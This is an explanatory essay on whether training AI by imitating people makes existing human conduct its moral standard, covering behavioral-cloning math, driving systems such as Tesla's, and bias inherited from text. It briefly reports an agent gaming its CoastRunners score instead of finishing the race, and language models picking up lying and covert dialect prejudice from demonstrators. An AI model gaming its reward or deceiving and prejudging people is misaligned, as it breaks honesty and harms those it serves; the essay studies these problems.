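# Does Training AI to Imitate People Make Existing Human Behavior the Moral Standard?

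## What imitation learning is and the objection to it

Imitation learning is a way of training a machine by example. Engineers record people, called demonstrators, doing something, and a training program adjusts a system until its behavior matches the recordings. Some robots learn this way from a human operator's movements, and the language models behind chatbots do so from human writing, on a far larger scale. Critics object that a system trained like this takes its standard of conduct from the people it copies, including their moral faults.

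### Learning from a record of what people did

Take a robot arm whose job is to load a dishwasher. An operator steers the arm by remote control through several hundred loads, while a computer stores, many times a second, what the camera showed and how the operator moved the controls. Each entry in the record pairs a situation with an act. Training then fits a policy, the rule by which the robot picks its next act, usually a set of probabilities over the acts open to it. The simplest version is behavioral cloning, in which the policy learns to predict the demonstrator's next act from the situation. *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on putting jobs in a good order, gives the usual formula for the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a record of N entries it comes to an average:

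$$\text{loss}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here s_i is the situation in entry i, a_i is the act the demonstrator chose there, and π is the policy, with adjustable numbers θ. If the operator turned a plate to the left and the policy had given that act a probability of 90%, the loss for that moment is about 0.11. At 10%, it is about 2.3. Training adjusts θ in small steps until the average loss over the whole record stops falling. The formula has no term for clean or broken plates, so if the operator always wedges the big pan over the spray arm, the robot learns to do that too.

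Imitation learning can also teach an agent to use language. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), researchers recorded people moving around a virtual space and typing requests to each other, such as to lift a yellow duck. They then trained one simulated agent to imitate both the movement and the typing. They spread each typed sentence over successive time steps so that the agent had to predict only one word at a time.

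A language model imitates only words. The situation is the text so far, the act is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the demonstrator is whoever wrote the passage. Suppose a forum post begins "I should of called." After "should", the training program looks up the probability the model gave to "of", the word the writer used. The higher that probability, the lower the loss, whether or not the grammar is correct. "Should have" is far more common in the training text, so the model mostly writes that, but it also learns where "should of" tends to appear.

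Next-word prediction is literally a form of imitation learning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that if each new token is treated as an action that simply extends the text, behavioral cloning with the logarithmic loss above is the standard objective of language-model pretraining. Developers call a model trained only to predict text a base model, and any later training post-training. Some of post-training is imitation too. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the further training on chosen examples, as relying mainly on next-token prediction. In an early case, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the imitation experiments used pairs of texts, one good and one bad, and trained the model only on the good one. The loss was the ordinary one, so whatever made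 the result "good" came from how the pairs were sorted. Developers usually follow imitation with preference training, which pushes a model toward outputs that people rate higher, and training on task rewards.

Copying can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to morals. A robot that tilts a plate slightly too far enters a situation the operator never encountered, so it has no example to follow and may err further. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) attributes this problem to later situations depending on earlier acts, which breaks the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent. Language models drift in a similar way, and some researchers have suspected that the cause is a basic limit of next-word prediction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* attributes the drift more to imperfect learning, which can result, for instance, from the model's design or the way people collected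 the data. More faithful copying would reduce all these failures, whereas the moral objection is about what happens when copying succeeds.

In reinforcement learning, the system instead tries things out, receives a number (the reward) for the results, and changes its policy to collect more reward. The reward need not depend on what people would have done, and the resulting behavior can be strange. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes an agent that learned the racing game CoastRunners from its score. It went round in circles, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, and never finished the race. A faithful copy of human players would presumably have finished, about as fast as they did. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the goal that would explain observed behavior and then has the system pursue that goal.

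### From Turing's chess player to machine ethics

The idea that machines should take their standards from people is about as old as the computer. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, which nobody had built yet. The chronology in the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Near the end, Turing asked for "fair play" for machines. He pointed out that we forgive mathematicians who blunder when they try new methods, and that they train for a long time and few add much to what they were taught. He argued that we shouldn't ask more of a machine, and that it must have contact with human beings "in order that it may adapt itself to their standards."

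His example was chess, where the opponent's moves would supply the contact, and he wasn't talking about morals. The moral reading comes from *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2018), which counts the passage as an early and overlooked contribution to work on value alignment, the effort to make AI conform to human values. Even on that reading, Turing is mostly concerned with whether people judge machines by the same standard they apply to each other. A chess machine that picked up its opponents' bad habits would lose games, and the losses would expose the habits. Moral life has no such test, or at least none that people agree on. In the same lecture, Turing also imagined a machine that rewrote its own instructions and so came to resemble a pupil who had learned much from his master and added more by his own work. One of the replies discussed below returns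 to that pupil.

In the 2000s, philosophers took up the question of how to make machines act morally, under the name of machine ethics. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, two of the field's founders, divided the possible designs into top-down ones, where a programmer writes in a moral theory or a set of rules, and bottom-up ones, where the machine learns its morals from experience. Gabriel and Ghazavi explain that top-down design looked unpromising because rules can conflict, as they do in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and because someone must first decide which moral theory is right. Bottom-up design seemed to avoid these problems, but it included more than imitation. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach describes a robot that learns by exploring various courses of action and being rewarded for the praiseworthy ones. This still requires someone to judge which actions deserve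 praise, while pure imitation does not.

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) raise the objection in passing in *Why Machine Ethics?*, as a problem with the Moral Turing Test that Allen and two colleagues proposed in 2000. In that test, an interrogator reads pairs of descriptions, one of something a person did and one of something a machine did, with all identifying marks removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. The problem is that being indistinguishable from humans "might set too low a standard". A machine that never shaded the truth to save face would stand out, and would fail the test for behaving better than we do.

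The same article also mentions the worry that bringing human psychology into machine ethics confuses the ethics people have with the ethics they should have. Allen and colleagues answered that how far emotional reactions belong to normal moral development is an open question, and that building machine ethics without regard to the facts about people would prejudge that question. They were also cautious about upbringing as a model, because it is an unreliable way for children to acquire morals and they saw no reason to expect more reliable results from machines.

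### Gabriel's question: whose examples?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) of DeepMind states the objection as it applies to machine learning. He begins with what he calls the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets them load whatever values they like later. Some who hold this view take comfort in the implication that the philosophical questions can wait.

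Gabriel doubts the simple thesis, because the method of building a system may limit which values can go in. His main example is reinforcement learning, where an agent that maximizes total reward over time has the same structure as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing the most happiness. Other moral theories fit less well. Some hold that people need only have enough of certain goods, and that more isn't always better. Rights aren't supposed to be added up the way an optimizer adds up rewards. Kantian and contractualist theories require an agent to understand what a reason is and put it through hypothetical tests, which most systems of the time were far from able to do. Gabriel concludes only that it "seems possible" that methods shape values. He keeps the simple thesis as a design ideal, since technology open to many moral views is worth having, but thinks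 engineers would have to aim for that openness deliberately.

His reasons concern reward maximizers and don't directly apply to imitation learners. Imitation raises a different problem for the simple thesis, because a system learns skill and values together from the same recordings, so its values aren't left blank to be filled in later. The data that shows how the operator loads plates also shows her carelessness about the pan, and a novelist's text contains both his grammar and his contempt for servants. However, developers of language models do work in the order that the simple thesis recommends, starting with text prediction and leaving most of the deliberate shaping of conduct to post-training. Experiments are needed to find out whether post-training replaces what text prediction instilled or only hides it.

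Gabriel then turns to methods meant to avoid spelling out moral principles. A machine might learn good conduct as an apprentice to a moral expert, or extract values from the recorded behavior of very many people. Or designers might place many agents in a simulated society and breed from those that seem most moral. (He classes imitation under inverse reinforcement learning, although behavioral cloning infers no goal. This doesn't affect his argument, since both need examples.) In each case, he argues, the question of what to align the machine with returns in another form. Who is the moral expert, and how could anyone reliably identify them? Which data should the machine learn from, and who decides? Should the data cover everyone's behavior, or leave out sociopaths and fundamentalists? Answering these questions requires a moral judgement that the machine's learning can't have supplied.

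He adds a shorter argument from the gap between what is and what ought to be. People could be mistaken, he says, so a machine can't become ethical just by learning from the choices they already make. He claims only that large bodies of human data cannot solve the problem by themselves, and he writes that there may still be good reasons to train machines to understand human values and intuitions.

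### The objection in four premises

Put together, the objection runs as follows.

1. Imitation training scores a system only on its match with the demonstrators.
2. The demonstrators' conduct contains moral errors, some of them unrecognized.
3. The system therefore reproduces those errors unless something else corrects them.
4. Using the method without a correction treats existing conduct as the standard.

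These claims are of quite different kinds. Premise 1 is about a formula, and anyone can check it against the loss function above. It applies whether or not the demonstrator is human. In *LM-GRASP*, the demonstrator is a search program that places jobs in a schedule, so the charge of inheriting human prejudice would not apply.

Premise 2 is the moral premise. Few would deny that people behave badly, but the objection depends on the word "unrecognized". A developer can filter out cruelty that everyone condemns, but an error that the developer shares with the demonstrators will pass every filter the developer thinks of. Gabriel and Ghazavi raise this case in a footnote, asking what to say about the design of technology when a whole society is in error, and whether societies have ways to find their own blind spots. They also concede that the question presupposes that moral error is possible,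 which some metaethical theories deny, and the objection doesn't arise under those theories.

Premise 3 is a prediction that experiments can test. It makes an exception for imitation combined with something else, so the argument counts only against imitation used alone. How much that exception allows depends on whether the "something else" has any source other than the people being imitated.

Premise 4 is the hardest to state precisely. The engineers who built the dishwasher robot don't think their operator defines good loading; they used her because they needed data and she was available. A fair version of the premise is that her habits function as the standard, whatever anyone believes, because training measures the robot against nothing else. This is a weaker charge than that the engineers endorse her habits, but it may be enough for the critics' argument.

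Defenders of imitation learning make two main replies. The first is that imitation is safer, because a system that copies people will mostly do things people do, while a system that maximizes a score may do something nobody thought to forbid. Defenders can accept all four premises and still make this reply, if they think the added safety outweighs the drawback. The second is that imitation need not stop at the human level, since a learner may, like Turing's pupil, end up better than its teachers. This is an argument against premise 3.

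### Three possible standards

"Existing human behavior" could mean what people do, what they approve of, or what they would endorse on reflection. Suppose a company trains a system on its past hiring decisions, and its managers have been passing over applicants with foreign names without noticing. A system that imitates their decisions will do the same. If asked, the managers say that names shouldn't count but that a two-year gap in a résumé should, so part of their practice is wrong by their own standards. If they then learned that most of those gaps came from nursing a sick parent, and had time to think about it, they might drop the rule about gaps. In that case, what they endorse on reflection would differ from both their conduct and their present opinions.

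People can approve of wrong things as well as do them. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite the Moral Machine experiment, which collected the intuitions of millions of people on whom a self-driving car should spare. Respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of people of higher status, a view Gabriel and Ghazavi describe as widely endorsed and hard to justify. For the reflective standard, they cite a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that a machine should aim at what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster", and were more the people we wished we were.

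The dishwasher robot's record contains only conduct, but when people write about what they did, they also condemn it, excuse it, preach against it and lie about it. A model that predicts human writing therefore learns to reproduce a good deal of approval and disapproval along with the conduct. A novel with a slave owner in it and a pamphlet against slavery are both demonstrations. The written record contains only pieces of what people would endorse on reflection, in places where somebody reconsidered and wrote down why. For most questions nobody has done that reflecting, so there is no considered judgment to copy.

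## How the training objective makes the demonstrator the target

Premise 1 of the objection is that imitation training scores a system only on its match with the demonstrators. A few lines of algebra prove the stronger claim that a policy behaving better than the demonstrators scores worse than an exact copy of them, and that a policy that never commits a fault they sometimes commit gets the worst possible score.

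### Splitting the loss in two

Suppose the record is so long that further entries no longer change the averages. Write p(a|s) for the share of the time that the demonstrators choose act a in situation s, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to the same act. In any one situation, the behavioral cloning loss is then

$$-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s) = \underbrace{-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s)}_{\text{entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\frac{p(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

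Entropy measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are, and is zero if they always do the same thing. It doesn't depend on the policy, so training can't change it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the demonstrators' frequencies. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) gives the loss in this form, as a KL divergence plus a constant.

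Training can therefore lower the loss only by shrinking the KL divergence, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The proof uses the fact that log x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1. Summing over the acts that demonstrators sometimes choose,

$$-\text{KL} = \sum_a p\log\frac{\pi}{p} \le \sum_a p\left(\frac{\pi}{p}-1\right) = \sum_a \pi - \sum_a p \le 0$$

So the KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if π and p agree on every act.

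Suppose that 80% of people selling a used car that has been in an accident tell the truth when a buyer asks about accidents, and 20% lie. A policy that copies them has a loss of 0.500 (in natural logarithms), all of it entropy. A policy that tells the truth 99% of the time has a loss of −(0.8 ln 0.99 + 0.2 ln 0.01), or 0.929. A policy that tells the truth only 35% of the time has a slightly lower loss, 0.926. A policy that never lies has an infinite loss, because it gives probability zero to the lies in the record and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

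If a policy starts out more honest than the demonstrator, training will undo that improvement. Let q be the policy's current probability of telling the truth, and suppose training adjusts the log odds of q, as is usual. Each honest answer in the record pushes the log odds up in proportion to 1 − q, and each lie pushes them down in proportion to q. The record is 80% honest, so at q = 0.99 the honest answers push up with a combined strength of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, while the lies push down with 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198. The two balance only at q = 0.8. If a policy lies more than 20% of the time, training instead raises its honesty to 80%, which is why some safety proposals add a KL penalty to keep a reward-seeking system near human conduct.

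The target is what the demonstrators do in each situation, which can differ a lot from their average behavior. Perhaps the 80% comes from four sellers who always tell the truth and a fifth who always lies. If something earlier in the conversation identifies the fifth seller, an exact imitator will always lie when imitating him and never when imitating the others. A developer could then get honest answers from an imitator by putting it in an honest seller's situation, without changing the loss.

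The result also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit them. In situations missing from the record, the loss does not constrain the policy, so its behavior there depends on how the model generalizes. Neither point undermines Premise 1, because the score still has no term for good conduct.

### Choosing the likeliest act

A trained policy gives each possible act a probability, and engineers decide how the system chooses among the acts. If it samples according to those probabilities, it lies about a fifth of the time, as the sellers do, but if it always picks the most likely act, it always tells the truth. This improves on the demonstrators' behavior, and the engineers achieved it without making a moral judgment about lying.

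But if the sellers lie 60% of the time, all with the same lie, a machine that always picks the most likely act will lie to every buyer, including the 40% who would have heard the truth from a person. The rule magnifies whatever is most common. Language-model developers can apply it partially by lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the model samples. At a temperature of 0.5, an honesty rate of 80% becomes about 94%, and a rate of 40% becomes about 31%.

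With more than two options, the likeliest act need not be what most people do. If 40% of sellers tell the truth and the rest divide evenly among three different lies, each lie has only 20%, and the truth wins. The rule removes faults that scatter in this way and entrenches the ones people share. (The same distinction decides when an average of many judgments beats the individuals behind it.)

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested both ways of choosing an act on four simulated bodies learning to move, with 4, 16 or 32 recorded runs to copy. In every comparison, the policy earned a higher average reward when it took its likeliest act than when it sampled. With 4 runs of a one-legged hopper, for instance, behavioral cloning averaged 1,435 points when it took the likeliest act and 764 when it sampled. The demonstrators were programs already trained by reinforcement learning for the same reward, so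 much of the variation in their acts was probably noise around a good act. Those conditions favor taking the likeliest act, but they don't hold for a population of sellers with a common motive to lie.

### What happens to minority conduct

The KL divergence changes if the two distributions swap places. Behavioral cloning uses the forward version, which averages over what the demonstrators do. The reverse version averages over what the policy does:

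$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}$$

For the sellers who tell the truth 80% of the time, the two compare as follows.

| Policy tells the truth | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% of the time | infinite | 1.609 |
| 35% | 0.426 | 0.477 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.429 | 0.181 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.223 |

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy matches the demonstrators exactly, so a model that can match them perfectly will do so under either. When it can't, the two lead to different policies. Forward KL requires the policy to leave some probability on everything the demonstrators do. Reverse KL penalizes the policy only modestly for dropping one of those acts, but heavily for acts that no demonstrator would perform.

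Imagine a record from a slaveholding society in which 3% of writers condemn slavery. Forward KL keeps them at 3%, and a policy that never condemns slavery has an infinite loss. Under reverse KL, a policy that leaves them out has a loss of only 0.03. If the 3% are instead people who torment animals, the losses are the same, but leaving them out is now the morally better result. Neither version can treat the abolitionists and the tormentors differently, because each takes into account only how common they are.

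Forward KL has another weakness when people differ. Suppose half of a town's shopkeepers refund a faulty kettle in full and the other half refuse. A policy trained with forward KL that can only output amounts close to a single value may settle on refunding half the price, which no shopkeeper does. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue for reverse KL because in many tasks it is enough to imitate any one of the ways people act. That is sensible when the choice is between passing a tree on the left or the right. But the shopkeepers who refuse refunds are arguably cheating their customers, so somebody should choose which group the policy copies.

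Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced an adversarial imitation method that trains two programs against each other. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrators' pairs of situation and act from the policy's, and the policy earns reward when the classifier mistakes its behavior for a demonstrator's. Although the policy learns by trial and error, it is rewarded for passing as a demonstrator. The method is close to an automated version of the Moral Turing Test and has the same drawback, because unusually good behavior reveals which one is the machine.

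Researchers disagree about how adversarial imitation methods handle varied demonstrations. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that AIRL, a later adversarial method, minimizes reverse KL, and they class both it and Ho and Ermon's method as leaning toward the most common behavior. Ke and colleagues instead group Ho and Ermon's method with behavioral cloning and say that both often blend different behaviors wrongly. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested whether favoring the most common behavior helps, but their results were inconclusive. They suggested trying tasks in which the experts act in several distinct ways, a description that would also fit moral conduct.

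### How a copy ends up worse than the original

In practice no policy matches its demonstrators exactly, and one error can lead to others, as with the robot's tilted plate. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that such errors can compound, giving a bound on how much worse the learner does than its demonstrator that grows with the square of the task's length.

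The square comes from adding up the steps that errors spoil. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step while it remains in familiar situations, and never recovers after an error. In a task of T steps, an error at the first step spoils all T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. When ε is small, the average total is about εT²/2 spoiled steps. With one error per thousand steps, a task of 100 steps has about 5 spoiled steps on average, and a task of 200 has about 19. If every error stayed isolated, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The real damage is usually smaller than this worst case because recovery is often possible, as when a driver who drifts out of lane steers back.

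The remedies let the learner practice. Ross and Bagnell propose training in several rounds, with the expert in control at first and the learned policy gradually taking over, and they tested this on a kart-racing game and Mario Bros. In a later method, DAgger, the expert says what they would have done in the situations the learner reaches. Another approach rewards the learner for reaching the same situations as the demonstrators, as well as for acting like them there. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged body, using four recorded runs. The average score was 82 for behavioral cloning and more than 6,000 for each of two methods that also matched the situations. One of those two used forward KL divergence and the other reverse, so the direction of the divergence can't explain the gap.

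Compounding error also makes inherited faults harder to identify. An imitator that misbehaves may have learned the fault from people, or its own errors may have accumulated, and an observer who sees only the misbehavior can't always tell which.

### Driving, where the rules are written down

Driving is a useful test because lawmakers have written down what drivers should do and sensors record what they actually do, so the difference can be measured. Traffic law isn't morality, though, and some speed limits are unreasonable.

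Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained *ChauffeurNet*, a driving policy developed at the self-driving company Waymo, on some 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous human driving. The network received a map seen from above, with other road users drawn as boxes, and predicted where the human driver would go over the next two seconds. Pure imitation wasn't enough, because the car got stuck behind a vehicle parked on a narrow street or hit it. They also warn that a network that sees its own recent motion may learn a shortcut. Human drivers slow down before they stop, so the network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing. With no human driver to slow the car first, it would never stop. They countered this by hiding the past motion in half of the training examples.

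The record contained no crashes, so it held no direct information about how to avoid one. The researchers therefore altered recorded paths, shifting the car by up to half a meter and turning it by up to 60 degrees, and let some of the altered paths run into other cars or off the road. They added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and also tried switching off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples. In 20 simulated encounters with a parked car, the version with all these changes crashed in 10%, while every other version crashed about half the time. It also recovered every time it started off-center before a bend, while the version trained only by imitation never did. It was worse at following a slow car, and sometimes tried to pass so aggressively that it grazed the edge of the road.

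Bansal and colleagues then compared the pure imitator with the full version on 10,000 new examples of human driving, measuring only how well each predicted the driver's path. The pure imitator predicted better, even though it had hit parked vehicles. The human drivers weren't hitting parked vehicles, so the added penalties mostly brought the policy back toward their level. The experiment is good evidence of compounding error and of how misleading a score for resemblance can be, but it doesn't show a machine surpassing the people it learned from.

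The researchers also suggest a way to impose rules after training. Since the network gives probabilities for where the car might go next, engineers could restrict the choice to paths that obey the speed limit. The researchers didn't test this, but such a limit would come from the law rather than from the demonstrators.

Tesla's experience with stop signs shows why that might matter. In August 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, broadcast a drive in a car running version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which learns from video of Tesla owners' driving. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports Musk's claim that no line of code made it stop at a stop sign. At one intersection the car slowed and rolled over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who ran the software team, said that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs, citing Tesla's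 data. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

If Elluswamy's figure is right, a perfect copy that sampled from human behavior would come to a full stop at one stop sign in 200, and a copy that always chose the most likely action would never stop fully. Musk's remark suggests that Tesla needed to correct the car's behavior and that the pressure to do so came from outside the record of human driving, though a single rolling stop on a livestream doesn't prove that the car learned it from people. Federal regulators were also considering the opposite solution, according to Visconti, a reporter for the trade site Teslarati, who described a study of whether self-driving cars should be free to imitate human habits that blur the rules, such as creeping at stop signs.

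Tesla has since described its target more narrowly. *Article 39*, Tesla's dossier of evidence for approval in Europe, includes test results from 2025 and describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans." Trained operators drove nearly two million miles by hand in Europe to supply examples. On test routes in six cities, the car handled 2,516 of 2,707 stop signs (92.9%) without the safety driver taking over. Of the 24 kinds of encounter in the results, only staying out of bus lanes had a lower rate, while the rate for crosswalks was 99.7%. Tesla counts none of the failures as safety-critical. The pass rate alone can't show whether the failures at stop signs came from imitating drivers who roll through them or from trouble recognizing the signs, though either could explain the result.

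There is also evidence that an imitator needn't be a worse driver overall than the people it copies. Tesla reports that its cars in North America had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, with the system on than when people drove the cars themselves with the active safety features on. The count is Tesla's own, and the company cautions that drivers choose when to use the system, possibly on easier trips. A person also supervises the system, so the comparison is between a human and a human with an imitator.

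In January 2026, Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was examining 62 complaints in an inquiry it opened after reports of cars running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Few people drive on the wrong side of the road, so that looks more like a failure to copy human drivers than a copied habit. Speeding near schools would fit the objection better. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that on October 9 the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video, and the agency has not yet decided whether to investigate. Even if the allegation is true, an observer outside the car could not tell whether it had missed the sign or learned to ignore it.

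In its European dossier, Tesla asks for permission to exceed the speed limit the car has detected when that suits the surrounding traffic. It supports the request with 708 random samples from its European test fleet, all taken when the car was already over the detected limit. In 98% of the 680 samples left after excluding slow traffic, the car went no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. Tesla offers other drivers' speed as evidence that its own is appropriate, whereas the engineers who built the dishwasher robot never claimed that their operator's habits were right. Tesla may have a point, since a car much slower than the traffic around it can be a hazard. But the samples only compare the car with nearby vehicles, and a safety case for speeding would also need crash rates for cars that kept to the limit on the same roads.

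## Which human faults language models pick up from human text

A language model learns only from what people chose to write down, whereas a car's sensors record what drivers do at a stop sign even if nobody would mention it. According to premise 2, people's conduct contains moral errors, and according to premise 3, an imitator reproduces them. How well this reasoning applies to language models depends largely on how closely people's writing matches their conduct.

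### Text as a record of conduct

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) compared how often things happen with how often people write about them, using counts of phrases in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" occurs 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" outnumbers "was on time" by about 15 to 1. In 2006, the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, yet plane crashes appear in the text more than twice as often.

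Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things appear in text and how often they happen. Writers leave out what their readers already know and prefer what readers will find interesting. Vanity may also play a part, since "won the race" is over six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, point out that language models tend to reproduce the wording patterns that recur most in their data. If a model's estimates of real events matched those frequencies, they would be far too high for murders and victories.

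Ordinary wrongdoing has the opposite problem. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the point of a sentence. They imply it instead, as "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. A moral error that a whole society shares probably enters text in the same way. A Victorian householder who complains that the boy came late to sweep the chimney takes it for granted that boys sweep chimneys. So text does contain the unrecognized errors that premise 2 depends on, but in sentences about something else, where a developer filtering for cruelty would have no reason to look.

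Models can correct for some reporting bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention color less often for objects with one typical color than for objects that come in several. Small models such as GPT-2 exaggerated that bias when researchers asked them about colors. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, put such questions to the much larger PaLM and GPT-3 and concluded that very large models can overcome part of the bias. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) similarly describes earlier work as showing that models overcome reporting bias to some extent but still reflect the biases of their training text. However, it is much harder to check how often people break their promises than what color a banana is.

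Text also includes novels, sermons and advertising. People who publish more count for more in the training loss, so someone who posts forty comments a day has far more influence on the model than someone who wrote a few letters in a lifetime. Because people write about the standards they profess as well as what they do, a model that imitates their writing may sound better or worse than they behave. For example, most replies on an advice forum recommend honesty, whether or not their writers are honest themselves.

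### How often people lie

Lying is one fault that psychologists have measured in people's conduct, without relying on what they write about themselves. *The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) combined data from 565 experiments, totaling 44,050 choices. In a typical coin-flip task, participants toss a coin in private and earn money for reporting heads. About 50% should get tails, so if 75% report heads, about half of those who got tails lied, though the experimenter never learns which ones. In other tasks, participants report a die roll that pays more for higher numbers, grade their own arithmetic puzzles, or advise another player when false advice pays better.

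In the average die-roll study, 52% of participants lied, compared with 48% for puzzles and 30% for coin flips. The rate was 42% for men and 38% for women. It was 49% in laboratory studies and 26% in field studies, but part of that gap reflects the mix of tasks. After adjusting for this and other differences, Gerlach and colleagues estimated the gap at 15 percentage points. About 77% of the experiments used student samples. There were also signs of publication bias, meaning that journals had published some kinds of results more readily than others.

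In *Meaningless Means #3*, a post on the blog Data Colada, the experimental researchers Joe, Leif and Uri (2023) argued that such averages describe little beyond what researchers happened to study. One of the studies in which nobody lied had 12 Franciscan nuns as participants. In another paper, people were offered a Lindt chocolate for reporting the winning side of a coin. The experiment had three conditions in each of 16 countries, so it entered the coin-flip average 48 times. Counting it once would raise that average from 30% to 35%. Gerlach and colleagues accepted several corrections and recalculated the rates, which were almost the same as before, at 30% for coin flips and 50% for die rolls. But they agreed that the averages depend on which experiments people had run.

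Most liars also lie much less than they could get away with. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) pooled 90 studies of private die rolls and similar tasks from 47 countries and found that people give up about three-quarters of the money they could earn by lying. Raising the payoff as much as 500-fold made little difference.

These experiments support premise 2 for a fault that everyone recognizes. They can't detect faults that no one recognizes, because an experimenter has to know what counts as cheating. They also show that people lie at different rates in different situations, which makes it hard to say how often a model would have to lie to match them. People lie at one rate when they report a die roll to a researcher and at another when the lie would make a fellow player lose money. In the advice games, false messages fell by about a percentage point for each extra dollar the other player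 stood to lose. A comparison between a model and people is therefore most informative when both have answered the same questions. In such a comparison, the model may show the fault as much as people do, more than they do, or not at all.

### Prejudice in word associations

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) showed that text alone can transmit human prejudices. They adapted the implicit association test, which measures how fast people sort words into categories. Most people sort faster when flowers are grouped with pleasant words than when insects are, and many sort faster when European American names are grouped with pleasant words than when African American names are. Instead of reaction times, they measured distances between word vectors. A word's vector is a list of numbers that a program computes from the words that appear near it in a large sample of web text. The distances followed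 both patterns. Nobody had post-trained the vectors, so the associations must have come from the text.

The vectors also linked occupations to women roughly in line with the share of women who actually held those jobs. These links describe the labor market fairly accurately, but they would still do harm in a program that screens job applicants. Some systems are unfair without having copied anyone's prejudice. Gabriel and Ghazavi cite face-analysis programs that performed poorly for women and for people who aren't white, which seems more like the result of too few good training examples than a fault copied from people.

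Dialect is a harder case, because people may judge a speaker by it without noticing. In the matched-guise test, which dates from 1960, participants hear the same passage in two accents and answer questions about the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) turned it into a test for language models. They took tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in Standard American English, placed each in a frame such as "He says '…'. He is", and compared the probabilities a model gave to various adjectives as the next word. For a trait t and n pairs of texts, where x is the African American version and y the standard one, the association score is

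$$q(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(t\mid x_i)}{p(t\mid y_i)}$$

A score of 0.1 means the trait is, on average, about 11% more likely after text in African American English, and a score of zero means the dialect makes no difference.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the models described African Americans comparatively positively when the prompt named their race, and negatively when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially wide in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hofmann and colleagues also reported that these hidden stereotypes were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in experiments, which began in 1933 with studies of American college students. This comparison may overstate how much the models amplified human prejudice, because the students knew they were judging a named group and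 some may have softened their answers, while the test for the models never mentioned race.

The wide gap in GPT-4 also doesn't show that post-training caused it, since commercial models differ in many ways at once. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran a cleaner comparison. They applied three kinds of preference training to the base version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, using a public dataset of paired replies in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful one. The base model already treated the two dialects differently, and none of the three methods changed the pattern much. Mistral, another open base model, started with a different pattern, which preference training also left mostly intact.

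Llama 3 associated African American English with both the most and the least favorable traits, and Standard American English with neutral ones. Almost every model tied less prestigious jobs to African American English. However, the strong version of that result came from tweets that differed in content as well as dialect, so their content may explain some of it. Barnhart and colleagues also examined Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had gone through much more post-training, and suspected that current methods can't substantially shift a model's biases without introducing new ones.

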